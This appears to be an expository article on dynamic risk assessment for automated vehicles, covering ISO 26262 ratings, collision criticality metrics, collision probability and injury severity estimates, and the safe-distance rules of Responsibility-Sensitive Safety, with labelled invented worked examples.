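# Dynamic risk assessment for automated vehicles and robots during operation

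## What dynamic risk assessment is and why it is done during operation

In dynamic risk assessment, a machine estimates risk while it operates. An automated car, a warehouse robot or a drone observes its surroundings, estimates how likely and how serious harm is in the present situation, and changes its behaviour in time if the estimated risk is too high. Safety engineers have traditionally studied hazards and fixed a product's safety requirements before it goes into use, which is called design-time hazard analysis. Dynamic risk assessment moves part of this work into operation, where the machine can measure things that the engineers had to assume.

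Dynamic risk assessment was developed for chemical plants before it was applied to cars. Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues (2017) recount in *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* that the classical risk analysis of a plant gave a picture "frozen in time", and that similar accidents kept happening, including Bhopal in 1984 and the Texas City refinery in 2005. Researchers responded by recalculating accident probabilities from live process data and near misses. Khastgir and colleagues object that none of these methods updated both the probabilities and the consequences in real time. This is a serious gap for cars, because the consequences of a collision change with the car's speed.

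### Hazard, risk and the three ratings

A hazard is a condition of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as brakes that respond late on a road with people on it. Risk is the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines risk in almost the same way, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Management Core*, set out. The standard also has the notion of a hazardous event, which is a hazard together with an operational situation. Late brakes in a car park and late brakes on a motorway make two hazardous events, and they differ a great deal in risk. (Some other standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as DATE's *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, the abstract of a conference session, points out.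 The automotive ratings rest on the definition by harm.)

ISO 26262 has engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity is the extent of the harm, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure is the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability is the ability of the driver or other people to avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

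The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously developers must build and test the parts concerned. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the standard's table to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 (S3, E4 and C3) gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, gives no ASIL.

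Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) applied the procedure for the US road safety agency in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. They listed the situations a vehicle might meet, 48 for lane centering and 201 for conventional brakes. They rated each hazard in the relevant situations and gave it the worst ASIL it had received in any of them, so one bad situation sets the requirement for all the others. For vehicles that drive without a driver on standby, they also assumed C3 throughout, because such a vehicle may not have a steering wheel. On the standard's table, a hazard that can kill then carries at least ASIL A in every situation except those so improbable that they rate E0.

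These ratings are less reliable than they appear. Khastgir and colleagues note that experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. A larger problem, according to Salem and colleagues, is that the standard does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or how much risk each ASIL is supposed to remove. This did little harm with driver assistance, because the human driver served as the reference for accepted risk. A driverless car has no such reference, and a machine that estimates its own risk needs a limit to compare the estimate with. Someone has to choose that limit, which is partly a moral decision.

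### What the worst case costs

Suppose a driverless delivery car loses the sensor that covers its right side. (The case and its numbers are invented.) At design time, the analysts considered this fault on a crowded shopping street, rated it S3, E4 and C3, and therefore required the car to stop where it is if the sensor fails. The fault occurs at five in the morning on an empty road, two kilometres from the depot. The car stops in its lane and waits for a truck to fetch it.

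In this hypothetical example, a car with a blind side that drives on slowly for a minute has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting somebody on the crowded street and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance on the empty road. If it stops in its lane instead, the chance that somebody runs into it during that minute is 1 in 100,000 on either road. Assuming equally bad injuries, stopping is 100 times safer than driving on in the crowded street, but 10 times more dangerous on the empty road.

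The literature mostly describes the harm from worst-case assumptions as lost performance. *SINADRA* (2020), which presents a framework for estimating risk from the driving situation, says these assumptions keep automated vehicles from their full potential. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, a project description from a robotics laboratory in Kaiserslautern, goes further and calls the resulting availability unacceptable. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) add in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that overcautious driving may also reduce safety. Much of this argument comes from one institute, Fraunhofer IESE in Kaiserslautern, whose researchers also develop the alternative.

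Fixed rules can also fail in the other direction. In *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, Wolf (2024) imagines a car following another on a motorway at a distance that is safe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules from Mobileye. The car in front swerves around a broken-down truck at the last moment, and the follower is too close to the truck to brake in time. In Wolf's other example, an off-road vehicle climbing a slope detects an obstacle, and its collision avoidance slows it down. This might be worse than hitting the obstacle, because the wheels lose grip and the vehicle slides and may roll over.

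Wolf argues that even if engineers add missing cases to the rules, the specification will always be incomplete, because circumstances change and new ones arise. Dynamic risk assessment has the same limitation, since engineers also have to decide in advance which features of a situation the risk model contains. A vehicle with a variable for traffic can learn during operation that the road is empty, but it cannot learn about a danger that none of its variables represents.

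R(h, s) denotes the risk of hazard h in situation s. Design-time analysis sets the requirement by the largest value of R(h, s) over all situations the vehicle might meet, whereas dynamic risk assessment uses R(h, s) for the current situation. Often the sensors can't determine which of several situations the vehicle is in, and a cautious system then has to use the largest value among those. A system that can observe nothing has to use the design-time worst case. Schneider and colleagues likewise say that a system must fall back on worst-case assumptions if it lacks enough information of known quality about its surroundings.

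### Observe, predict, rate, adapt

Schneider and colleagues find that every form of dynamic risk assessment involves the same three tasks. The system observes the features of the situation that affect risk, predicts how they will develop under some assumptions, and rates the risk of the predicted situation. In a fourth step, the system adapts its behaviour, and the assessment starts again.

Take a car that drives at 30 km/h past a row of parked vans near a school, again with invented numbers.

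1. **Observe.** The car measures its own speed, the gap to the vans and the wetness of the road, and its map shows the school.
2. **Predict.** A motion model, which is a set of assumptions about where vehicles and people will be in the next seconds, gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps out from between the vans.
3. **Rate.** At 30 km/h the car would hit half of the people who step out and injure them seriously, so the chance of a serious injury is 5 in 10,000. At 15 km/h it would hit one in ten, and lightly, which makes 1 in 10,000.
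4. **Adapt.** The car slows to 15 km/h, and the loop begins again with the new speed as one of its inputs.

In this example nobody has stepped out yet, so there is no second road user to apply a purely physical measure to. One such measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both moved as predicted. The warning comes instead from knowledge about schools and parked vans. Schneider and colleagues similarly think physical measures are insufficient because they leave out what is known about how road users interact, and favour models that can include this knowledge.

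All of this has to happen quickly. *ReSonAte* (2021), another framework for risk assessment during operation, mentions deadlines of tens of milliseconds. Software engineers call the loop MAPE, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Prediction and rating are both part of the analysis.

### Outside risk and the system's own capabilities

The delivery car with the dead sensor needed to assess both how dangerous the road was and how well it could still drive. Schneider and colleagues separate these assessments and call only the first dynamic risk assessment. It treats the vehicle as a black box and works out what a given fault or manoeuvre would lead to in the present situation. The second, dynamic capability assessment, covers the health of the vehicle's parts, the quality of its sensor data in the current weather, and whether it is still inside its operational design domain, the conditions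 (roads, weather, speeds) it was designed for. Where several machines work together, dynamic capability assessment also covers what the others can guarantee, which they may declare in conditional safety certificates.

An attacker taking over a car's satellite positioning shows why the separation is useful. The attack removes the same capability wherever the car is, but *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (2023) observes that the assessed risk should differ between a car in a parking lot and one on a motorway. A system that monitored only its own health would treat the two cases alike.

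Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built an estimator for the capability side. They used a design-time hazard analysis and fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, to identify the conditions that affect a system's functions. They combined these conditions with the uncertainties of the data and the model in a Bayesian network, which updates probabilities as observations come in. The design-time analysis supplies the network's structure. During operation, the network takes in the current conditions and returns the system's expected performance together with its variance. Their case study is the object detector of a self-parking car.

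Frameworks differ on whether to assess a vehicle's capability separately from the risk of the outside situation. *DEV* (2025), a framework that raises or lowers a car's level of automation as conditions change, combines driver, vehicle and road in one quantity by defining risk as the ability or inability to perform the driving task safely at that moment. Schneider and colleagues concede that even separate assessments overlap. Poor visibility in fog lowers the camera's estimated capability, and it also raises the estimated risk because the outside situation is harder to judge. Designers have to decide which assessment should account for the fog, or the vehicle will slow down for it twice.

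### Three places for the assessment

A path planner is the software that computes where an automated vehicle will drive over the next few seconds. Schneider and colleagues sort existing risk assessment methods by how they relate to the planner.

A planner can treat risk as a constraint, rejecting any path that exceeds a set limit as it searches for one to follow. The risk estimate must be quick to compute because the planner may need it for many paths. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) proposes such an estimate. It models each vehicle as a set of areas, such as overlapping circles, because the severity of a collision depends on where the two vehicles meet. Its sample implementation calculates severity from kinetic energy. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a planner with a risk limit drove much as humans do, though only in static surroundings.

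One approach is to have a separate component check the planner's finished path before the vehicle follows it. The check does not depend on how the planner produced the path, which helps when the planner is a neural network, because engineers have no adequate way to analyse what such a network has learned. If the checker can only accept or reject a path, the vehicle also needs a fallback, such as a controlled stop, for when the checker rejects one.

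A monitor can adjust the planner's safety parameters, such as the following distance or top speed, to suit the situation, without assessing any particular path. Schneider and colleagues suggest adjusting the parameters of RSS this way, because engineers fix them at design time and human drivers often follow more closely than the resulting distances allow.

Khastgir and colleagues developed a monitor of this kind that rates severity, exposure and controllability while the car drives. In their sample rules for severity, a car travelling above 16 km/h towards a pedestrian who moves at just under 6 km/h rates S3. Below 11 km/h, the same encounter rates S1. If exposure and controllability stay at E4 and C3, slowing down reduces the sum from 10 to 8 and the ASIL from D to B. This is an odd use of the scale, because an ASIL specifies how carefully developers must build a part, and the part can't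 be rebuilt while the car is driving. Khastgir and colleagues use the level as an alarm threshold. One of the questions for discussion at the DATE session was whether it makes sense to compute integrity levels during operation.

A monitor that can relax a safety margin may do so when the risk is too high. Schneider and colleagues accept that risk models built with machine learning may not be as reliable as safety standards require conventional software to be. They would keep a simple, conventionally built layer of protection underneath that is responsible for safety if the risk estimate is wrong.

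The check on a finished path and the adjusting monitor both resemble the review of plans made by AI agents. An AI agent here is a language-model system that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to edit files or change a database. Its action plan is the sequence of steps it proposes, and a plan evaluator is the component or person that judges the plan before the agent carries it out. Like the path checker, the evaluator can read the whole proposal before anything happens, and it needs no access to the inside of the model. The counterpart of the monitor would change the limits on all plans rather than judge each one, for instance by withdrawing permission to delete files while the backup system is down. A constraint inside the planner is harder to carry over, because a language model does not ordinarily search through a list of candidate plans with a risk figure attached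 to each. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, describes many programs that use a similar loop to monitor themselves and change their own configuration. Most choose a change by its expected benefit and some also by its cost, but very few estimate its risk.

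## Measuring how close a collision is

To rate how dangerous a traffic scene is, a car has to use the distances and speeds it measures to compute criticality metrics, which are numbers that each represent some aspect of the danger. Road safety researchers developed the first ones around 1970 to study near misses between human drivers, because crashes are too rare to show quickly where a road is dangerous. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) compares 43 metrics for use in automated vehicles. Most of them measure a single aspect of danger, such as the time left before a collision or the braking needed to avoid it, so two metrics can give completely different ratings for the same scene.

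### One car following another

Suppose a car drives at v₁ = 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind another that drives at v₂ = 15 m/s, with a gap of d = 30 m between them. These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked scenes.

If neither car changes its speed, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second. The time to collision (TTC) is

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) = 30 / 5 = 6 s.

TTC is infinite if the car behind is no faster than the one in front. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, give 1.5 s as a common threshold for danger, so 6 s is comfortable. TTC doesn't account for how well the car can brake, so it is the same 6 s on dry asphalt and on ice. It also doesn't account for how hard the impact would be.

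Time headway is the time the car behind needs to reach the place where the car in front is now:

THW = d / v₁ = 30 / 20 = 1.5 s.

Several countries base recommendations and fines on time headway. The formula doesn't include the speed of the car in front, so the headway would still be 1.5 s if that car were standing still.

The required deceleration is the constant braking with which the car behind would just match the other's speed as the gap runs out:

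a = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d) = 25 / 60 ≈ 0.42 m/s².

This is very gentle braking, since a car can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road. The formula assumes that the car in front keeps its speed and that the brakes act at once, and it leaves no gap at the end. Westhofen and colleagues describe a variant that preserves a safety time. If the follower must end up one second behind, only 15 m of the gap are available for braking and the result doubles to 0.83 m/s². They also describe the brake threat number, which is the required deceleration divided by the strongest braking available. Without the safety time, it is 0.05 on the dry road and 0.42 on ice that allows only 1 m/s². At 1 or above, braking cannot prevent the collision.

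Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the second one entering it:

PET = (time the second enters) − (time the first leaves).

If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path at 10.0 s and the car reaches that spot at 11.2 s, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 s. It would still be 1.2 s if the car had arrived at the same moment going twice as fast, or after the driver had braked hard to let the pedestrian across. Salah and colleagues stress another limitation, which is that the PET is known only once the encounter is over. A roadside system can count low PETs and change the traffic lights for the next cycle, but a car can't use an observed PET to avoid the same pedestrian.

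If both cars instead drive at 20 m/s, still 30 m apart, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, yet the situation may be more dangerous than before. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, so the car behind has 55 m to stop. With equally good brakes, the car behind also needs 25 m, plus whatever distance it covers before its brakes act. It covers the remaining 30 m in 1.5 s, which is its headway, so it crashes if it takes longer than that to react. A loaded van in its place that reacts after 1 s but brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 60 m, and hits the car in front at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Of the three car-following metrics, only headway still gives any indication of this danger. The safe distance in RSS comes from the same kind of braking scenario.

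### Why the motion model decides the answer

TTC depends on the motion model used to predict where the two road users will be. In the scene with equal speeds, the model assumed that both cars would keep their speed. Suppose the car in front has just begun to brake at 2 m/s². A model that assumes this braking will continue predicts a collision after √30, or about 5.5 s, while the constant-speed model still returns infinity at that instant. Researchers call the version that includes acceleration "modified TTC".

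At intersections, the constant-speed model often fails altogether. Westhofen and colleagues explain that the paths of two vehicles may well cross there, but if the model treats each vehicle as a point, TTC is finite only if both points would reach the crossing at exactly the same time. For example, two cars might approach a crossing point at right angles, both at 10 m/s, one from 20 m away and the other from 24 m. Their centres reach the point after 2.0 s and 2.4 s, so the point model predicts no collision. But if both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the second drives into the side of the first after about 2.1 s.

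Two-dimensional TTC avoids this error by predicting the rectangles that the vehicles cover and returning the time of their first overlap. The sideways dimension matters in lane changes, for example. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) uses two-dimensional TTC, assuming constant speed and heading, to study drivers who change lanes to get around a crash. TTC fell below 2 s in 41% of these manoeuvres, compared with 16% of other mandatory lane changes and 9% of discretionary ones. Salah and colleagues report that one-dimensional TTC can differ from the higher-dimensional result by roughly 20%, even for critical values below 1.5 s. Two-dimensional TTC needs continuous estimates of each vehicle's heading and size, which a poor sensor may not supply.

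Another remedy is to drop the requirement that both cars arrive together. Predicted encroachment time is the difference between their predicted arrival times at the crossing point, here 0.4 s. It changes smoothly if one car speeds up slightly, whereas TTC can jump from a few seconds to infinity after a small change in heading. But a difference of 0.4 s means little if the cars are still ten seconds away, because either may change speed before then. A scaled version therefore multiplies the difference by the sum of the arrival times. This gives 1.76 s² for cars that arrive after 2.0 s and 2.4 s, and 8.16 s² for 10.0 s and 10.4 s. One combined metric that Westhofen and colleagues describe counts the required acceleration only if the scaled value is below 3 s².

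A motion model can also be too cautious. Worst time to collision is the time until the earliest collision that could result from any movements both road users can physically make. It accounts for the car in front braking hard, but in city traffic almost every passing car could swerve into the vehicle's path. Westhofen and colleagues rejected the metric for a left-turn study because it couldn't separate harmless passing from close encounters.

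### From one predicted path to many

Instead of betting on one future or preparing for all of them, a car can estimate in what share of plausible futures it would crash. The standard method is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing many random futures from the motion model and counting. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, set it out as an algorithm:

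1. Draw a starting position and speed for each vehicle from the range that the sensor readings allow.
2. Move all vehicles forward by one short time step, drawing their movements at random from the motion model.
3. Check whether any two vehicles overlap. If they do, count a collision and stop this run.
4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cutoff time.
5. Start again with a new draw, and at the end divide the number of collisions by the number of runs.

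If 12 of 1,000 sampled futures contain a collision, the estimated probability p is 1.2%. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n samples, or about 0.34 percentage points here. This is small enough to distinguish 1.2% from 5%, but 1,000 samples are too few to estimate the probability of much rarer events. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000,000, as for the half-blind delivery car on its empty road, 1,000 samples will contain no collisions 99.9% of the time. They would often contain none even if the probability were 1 in 10,000. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value, the car would need about 100 million samples.

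How accurate the estimate must be depends on what the car does with it. Motro and colleagues derive the best threshold for an alarm from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a missed collision + cost of a false alarm).

If a missed collision is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when the estimated probability of collision exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, well below an estimate of 1.2%. A lower threshold requires more samples, because the sampling error has to be small relative to the threshold. The time step also has to be short enough that two simulated vehicles can't pass through each other between checks. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and ten checks a second, they move 2 m closer between checks.

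Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, point out that random sampling error can make a path satisfy a planner's limit on collision probability in one run and violate it in the next. With a limit of 1%, estimates of 0.8% and 1.2% for the same path would be ordinary. The planner may then fail to settle on a path, or accept one whose true collision probability is above the limit.

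Their alternative calculates the probability without sampling. It covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, which make collisions easier to describe mathematically, and integrates over the other vehicle's uncertain position and heading. The circles stick out beyond the bodywork, so the result tends to be too high. A single circle around a car of 4.5 by 1.8 m needs a radius of 2.42 m, which would make most neighbouring lanes look blocked. Three circles need a radius of only 1.17 m each and stick out 27 cm at the sides. The result is guaranteed not to be too low only if the assumed distribution of the other car's movements is correct. If it is wrong, both the calculated and the sampled probability will be wrong, and the standard error won't reflect this.

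Any such probability also needs a time horizon. In an example from *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017), the probability of a collision rises above 60% within the first six seconds. The probability over one second would be different, so a limit of 1% is meaningful only with a stated period.

### How bad the collision would be

A risk estimate also needs the severity of the collision. A common measure for collisions between vehicles is delta-v, a vehicle's change in speed during the impact. If the two cars in the first scene have the same mass and collide at a closing speed of 5 m/s, each changes its speed by 2.5 m/s. Westhofen and colleagues cite a formula by Joksch in which the probability of a death is roughly (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴, or about 1 in 26,000 for this collision. If the car in front were standing still and the other hit it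 at 20 m/s, delta-v would be 10 m/s and the probability 256 times higher, about 1%. If the masses differ, the lighter vehicle has the larger delta-v.

When a car brakes too late to stop, a small increase in its initial speed can cause a larger increase in its impact speed. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 m from a pedestrian, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s. At 17 m/s it would hit at about 10 m/s, so an extra 2 m/s at the start adds about 5 m/s at impact. The faster car travels farther before its brakes act, so it has less distance in which to lose more kinetic energy.

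For pedestrians, age matters nearly as much as speed. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a statistical model by Saadé and others, fitted to real accidents, in which the probability of death P depends on the speed V and the pedestrian's age A:

P = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), with x = −8.0941 + 0.0012 V² + 0.0525 A.

The paper gives no unit for speed, but km/h yields plausible results. At 50 km/h, the probability that a collision kills the pedestrian is 2.9% for a 30-year-old and 24% for a 75-year-old. At 30 km/h, the figures are 0.4% and 4.4%. If the probability of a collision is 1.2%, the overall risk of killing the pedestrian at 50 km/h would be about 3.5 in 10,000 for the younger person and 29 in 10,000 for the older. A car can rarely estimate a pedestrian's age with confidence, so its designers have to choose an age to assume.

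EPSM grades how dangerous the errors of a car's object detector are. It converts TTC to a score between 0 and 1, using a curve that is near 1 at 1 s, passes 0.5 at 2.5 s and is near 0 at 4 s. It does the same for the time and distance of the closest encounter and for vehicles behind, then multiplies the highest score by a severity score. The product can rank objects by importance, but it isn't an estimate of risk, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such encounters end in a collision. Checking a limit on injuries per hour requires probabilities.

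### Pedestrians and cyclists

Motion models that work for cars suit pedestrians badly, because a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect on simulated accident scenes. TTC found only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical in the dataset, though 99% of those it marked as critical were labelled so. The distance rules of RSS found 28%, and 61% of their warnings were correct.

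The paper's own metric outlines the area a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, shifted slightly forward because turning round takes time. It classes a pedestrian as critical if this area overlaps with the space the car could reach, or if the pedestrian is already on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. The metric found 45% of the critical pedestrians, and 96% of its warnings were correct. This is a large improvement, but the comparison may favour the new metric because the labels come partly from existing metrics and partly from an analysis that shares some of its assumptions, such as drawing a zone around each pedestrian. A machine-learning classifier in the same paper found 94% of critical road users of all kinds, but the researchers chose its decision threshold on the test data, which inflates the result.

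Other studies from 2026 address the weaknesses of single metrics by pairing them. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (2026) combines modified TTC, which needs a predicted collision, with a metric that doesn't, the predicted arrival time of whoever reaches the crossing point later. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) pairs the time advantage between pedestrian and vehicle with DST, a braking measure it defines as the deceleration needed divided by the average deceleration that occurred. The review by Westhofen and colleagues defines DST differently, as the deceleration needed to keep a safety time, so anyone comparing DST values across papers has to check the formula first.

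Using two metrics can also show whether a result depends on the metric chosen. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) calculated how often simulated encounters became conflicts, once with a version of TTC and once with PET. With the TTC version, the conflict rate stayed below 40% if either the vehicle or the pedestrian moved slower than 1 m/s and exceeded 80% as both approached 3.0 to 3.5 m/s.

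Measuring how close a vehicle is to hitting a cyclist also requires accounting for sideways movement. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) examined a near miss between a heavy vehicle and a bicycle, recorded by a laser scanner at an intersection. The heavy vehicle had enough room to stop, measured along its direction of travel, but the bicycle moved quickly into its path from the side. A metric computed only along the lane would have missed this danger. A planner for encounters with cyclists can also treat closeness itself as harm. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) records a collision whenever the car comes within 1 m of the cyclist.

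Simplifying a metric can be reasonable within limits. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates TTC for e-scooters as distance divided by the car's speed, on the grounds that the car is much faster. For a car travelling at 10 m/s and a scooter 15 m ahead, this gives 1.5 s. If the scooter is moving away at 5 m/s, the true TTC is 3 s, so the warning comes early, which does little harm. If it is moving towards the car at 5 m/s, the true TTC is 1 s, so the warning comes late.

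### Choosing a metric for the scene

Westhofen and colleagues recommend listing what the application requires, ranking those requirements, and discarding metrics that fail them, starting with the most important requirement. They demonstrate this on simulated left turns across oncoming traffic. They first removed metrics made for pedestrians, then those made for car following, such as headway, and then those that need a predicted collision, including TTC. The remaining metrics included required acceleration, PET, the predicted version of PET and several collision probabilities. PET could stay because the researchers analysed each simulation after it had finished, but a car making the turn would have to use the predicted version. The review acknowledges that many of the judgements behind this selection are expert opinion, and the selection does not establish whether a metric predicts real crashes.

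The right threshold depends on its use. For time to brake, the time left before braking can no longer prevent a collision, the review cites a minimum of 0.4 s for treating braking as an option in an emergency, but 1 s for identifying critical scenes in simulations. Salah and colleagues also propose keeping four quantities separate: how many people are exposed, how close a collision is, how severe it would be, and how long the danger lasts. A two-second TTC that persists for ten seconds may call for a different response from one that lasts an instant, and a single combined score would hide the difference.

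| Scene | Metric to start with | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Closing in on a slower car | TTC and required deceleration | Braking available on this road surface |
| Following at equal speed | Time headway | Hard braking by the car in front |
| Crossing or turning traffic | Two-dimensional TTC and predicted encroachment time | Required acceleration, including sideways |
| Pedestrian near the car's path | Overlap with the area the pedestrian can reach | Impact speed and assumed age |
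| Cyclist or scooter alongside | Two-dimensional TTC and sideways distance | A sudden move into the lane |
| Several plausible futures | Collision probability | Time horizon, number of samples and motion model |
| Review after the drive | PET | Speeds and any hard braking |

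## Checking a planned path against the worst case

Some methods check only whether a collision is possible, not how probable it is. Their designers set limits on what other road users might do, such as how hard they might brake, and the car rejects any plan that could end in a collision within those limits. Researchers can sometimes prove in advance that a car following such a method won't cause a collision. The proof holds only if everyone stays within the limits, so much of the dispute about these methods is over which limits to choose.

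### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced RSS because they saw a gap in ISO 26262. The standard covers faults in a car's hardware and software, but a fault-free car can still crash if its software makes a bad driving decision. RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five common-sense rules: keep enough distance to the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

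The formula for the first rule comes from a worst case. The car in front, travelling at speed v₂, suddenly brakes at b₂, the highest rate it might ever reach. The car behind, travelling at speed v₁, accelerates at its maximum rate a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at b₁, the minimum rate its designers can guarantee.

- During the response, the car behind covers v₁ρ + ½aρ².
- It then has a speed of v₁ + aρ and needs another (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) to stop.
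- The car in front covers v₂² / (2b₂) before it stops, and the car behind can use this distance too.

The safe distance is therefore

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response takes 1 s, and the car behind accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² at most. (These values are invented, as are those in the other worked examples.) The safe distance is

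d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

If a wet road reduces the guaranteed braking of the car behind to 3 m/s², the distance grows to about 76.7 m. This calculation keeps the front car's braking at 8 m/s² because that car could have better tyres, even if the road is just as wet there.

In the earlier car-following scene the gap was 30 m, which is 26.5 m too short even with the better braking. In the worst case, the car in front would already have stopped when the car behind hit it at 14.6 m/s (52 km/h). A gap of 30 m would be enough only if both cars slowed to about 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). In that scene, however, 30 m was enough for a driver with equally good brakes who reacted within 1.5 s. For a reaction time of 1 s, equal brakes and no acceleration, the formula gives only 20 m. The worst case requires 36.5 m more, about 30 m of which comes from assuming that the car behind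 may brake only half as hard as the one in front.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough if the car in front brakes harder, because once both cars have the same speed, the one in front becomes slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) noticed that the formula can fail if the car behind has the better brakes. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the one in front at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 m. But the car behind gains 3 m on the other during the response and another 4.5 m before their speeds match, so it needs 7.5 m. With a gap of only 1.25 m, the cars would collide before reaching their calculated stopping places. Koopman and colleagues therefore also calculate the distance needed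 until the speeds match, and use the larger of the two results.

### From one safe state to the next

When the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than the assumed maximum rate. It must then brake at no less than the guaranteed rate until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the distance is unsafe.

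Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front:

1. The car starts from a standstill or at a safe distance.
2. While the distance is safe, no collision can happen, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
3. When the gap shrinks to the safe distance, it is still just long enough for the worst case. If the car now makes the proper response, it either regains a safe distance or stops in time.
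4. Either way the car is in a safe state again, and the argument starts over.

A collision probability covers a limited number of seconds, but this argument covers the whole drive. It also works in heavy traffic, because the car can calculate the proper response to each vehicle separately and follow the strictest one. For this to work, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose rules that would not conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached quickly from behind, that rule could conflict with braking for the car ahead.

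RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car changing lanes just ahead of another is already too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when the sideways distance also becomes too short. The car cutting in must then stop moving sideways, and it is responsible for the collision if it carries on. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. In one example, each car drives at 10 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s. If the car in the correct lane then brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need 64 m between them at the start.

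Wolf's motorway example, in which the car in front swerves around a broken-down truck, shows where the induction can fail. The gap to the truck becomes unsafe while the follower can't see the truck, so the follower can't begin the proper response in time.

### What the proof assumes about other drivers

The proof for one lane assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than b₂ and never rolls backwards. The car behind can't inspect the brakes of the car in front, so b₂ is always a guess. A higher value covers more cars but requires longer gaps.

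| Assumptions, with both cars at 20 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 56.5 m |
| Guaranteed braking of the car behind is 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| The car behind responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| The car in front brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 48.2 m |
| The car in front might stop instantly | 81.5 m |

A faster response and better brakes shorten the required distance without reducing safety, provided the car really has them. Assuming that the car in front brakes more gently also shortens the distance, but if that car does brake at 8 m/s², a follower at 48.2 m is more than 8 m too close. In the last row, the car in front counts as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under this assumption. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver may expect of the others.

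Even with perfect values, RSS guarantees only that the car will not *cause* an accident. When a car on a motorway has others in front, behind and on both sides, one of them could hit it whatever it does. It could avoid such situations only by not driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise an end to collisions only if every road user follows the rules.

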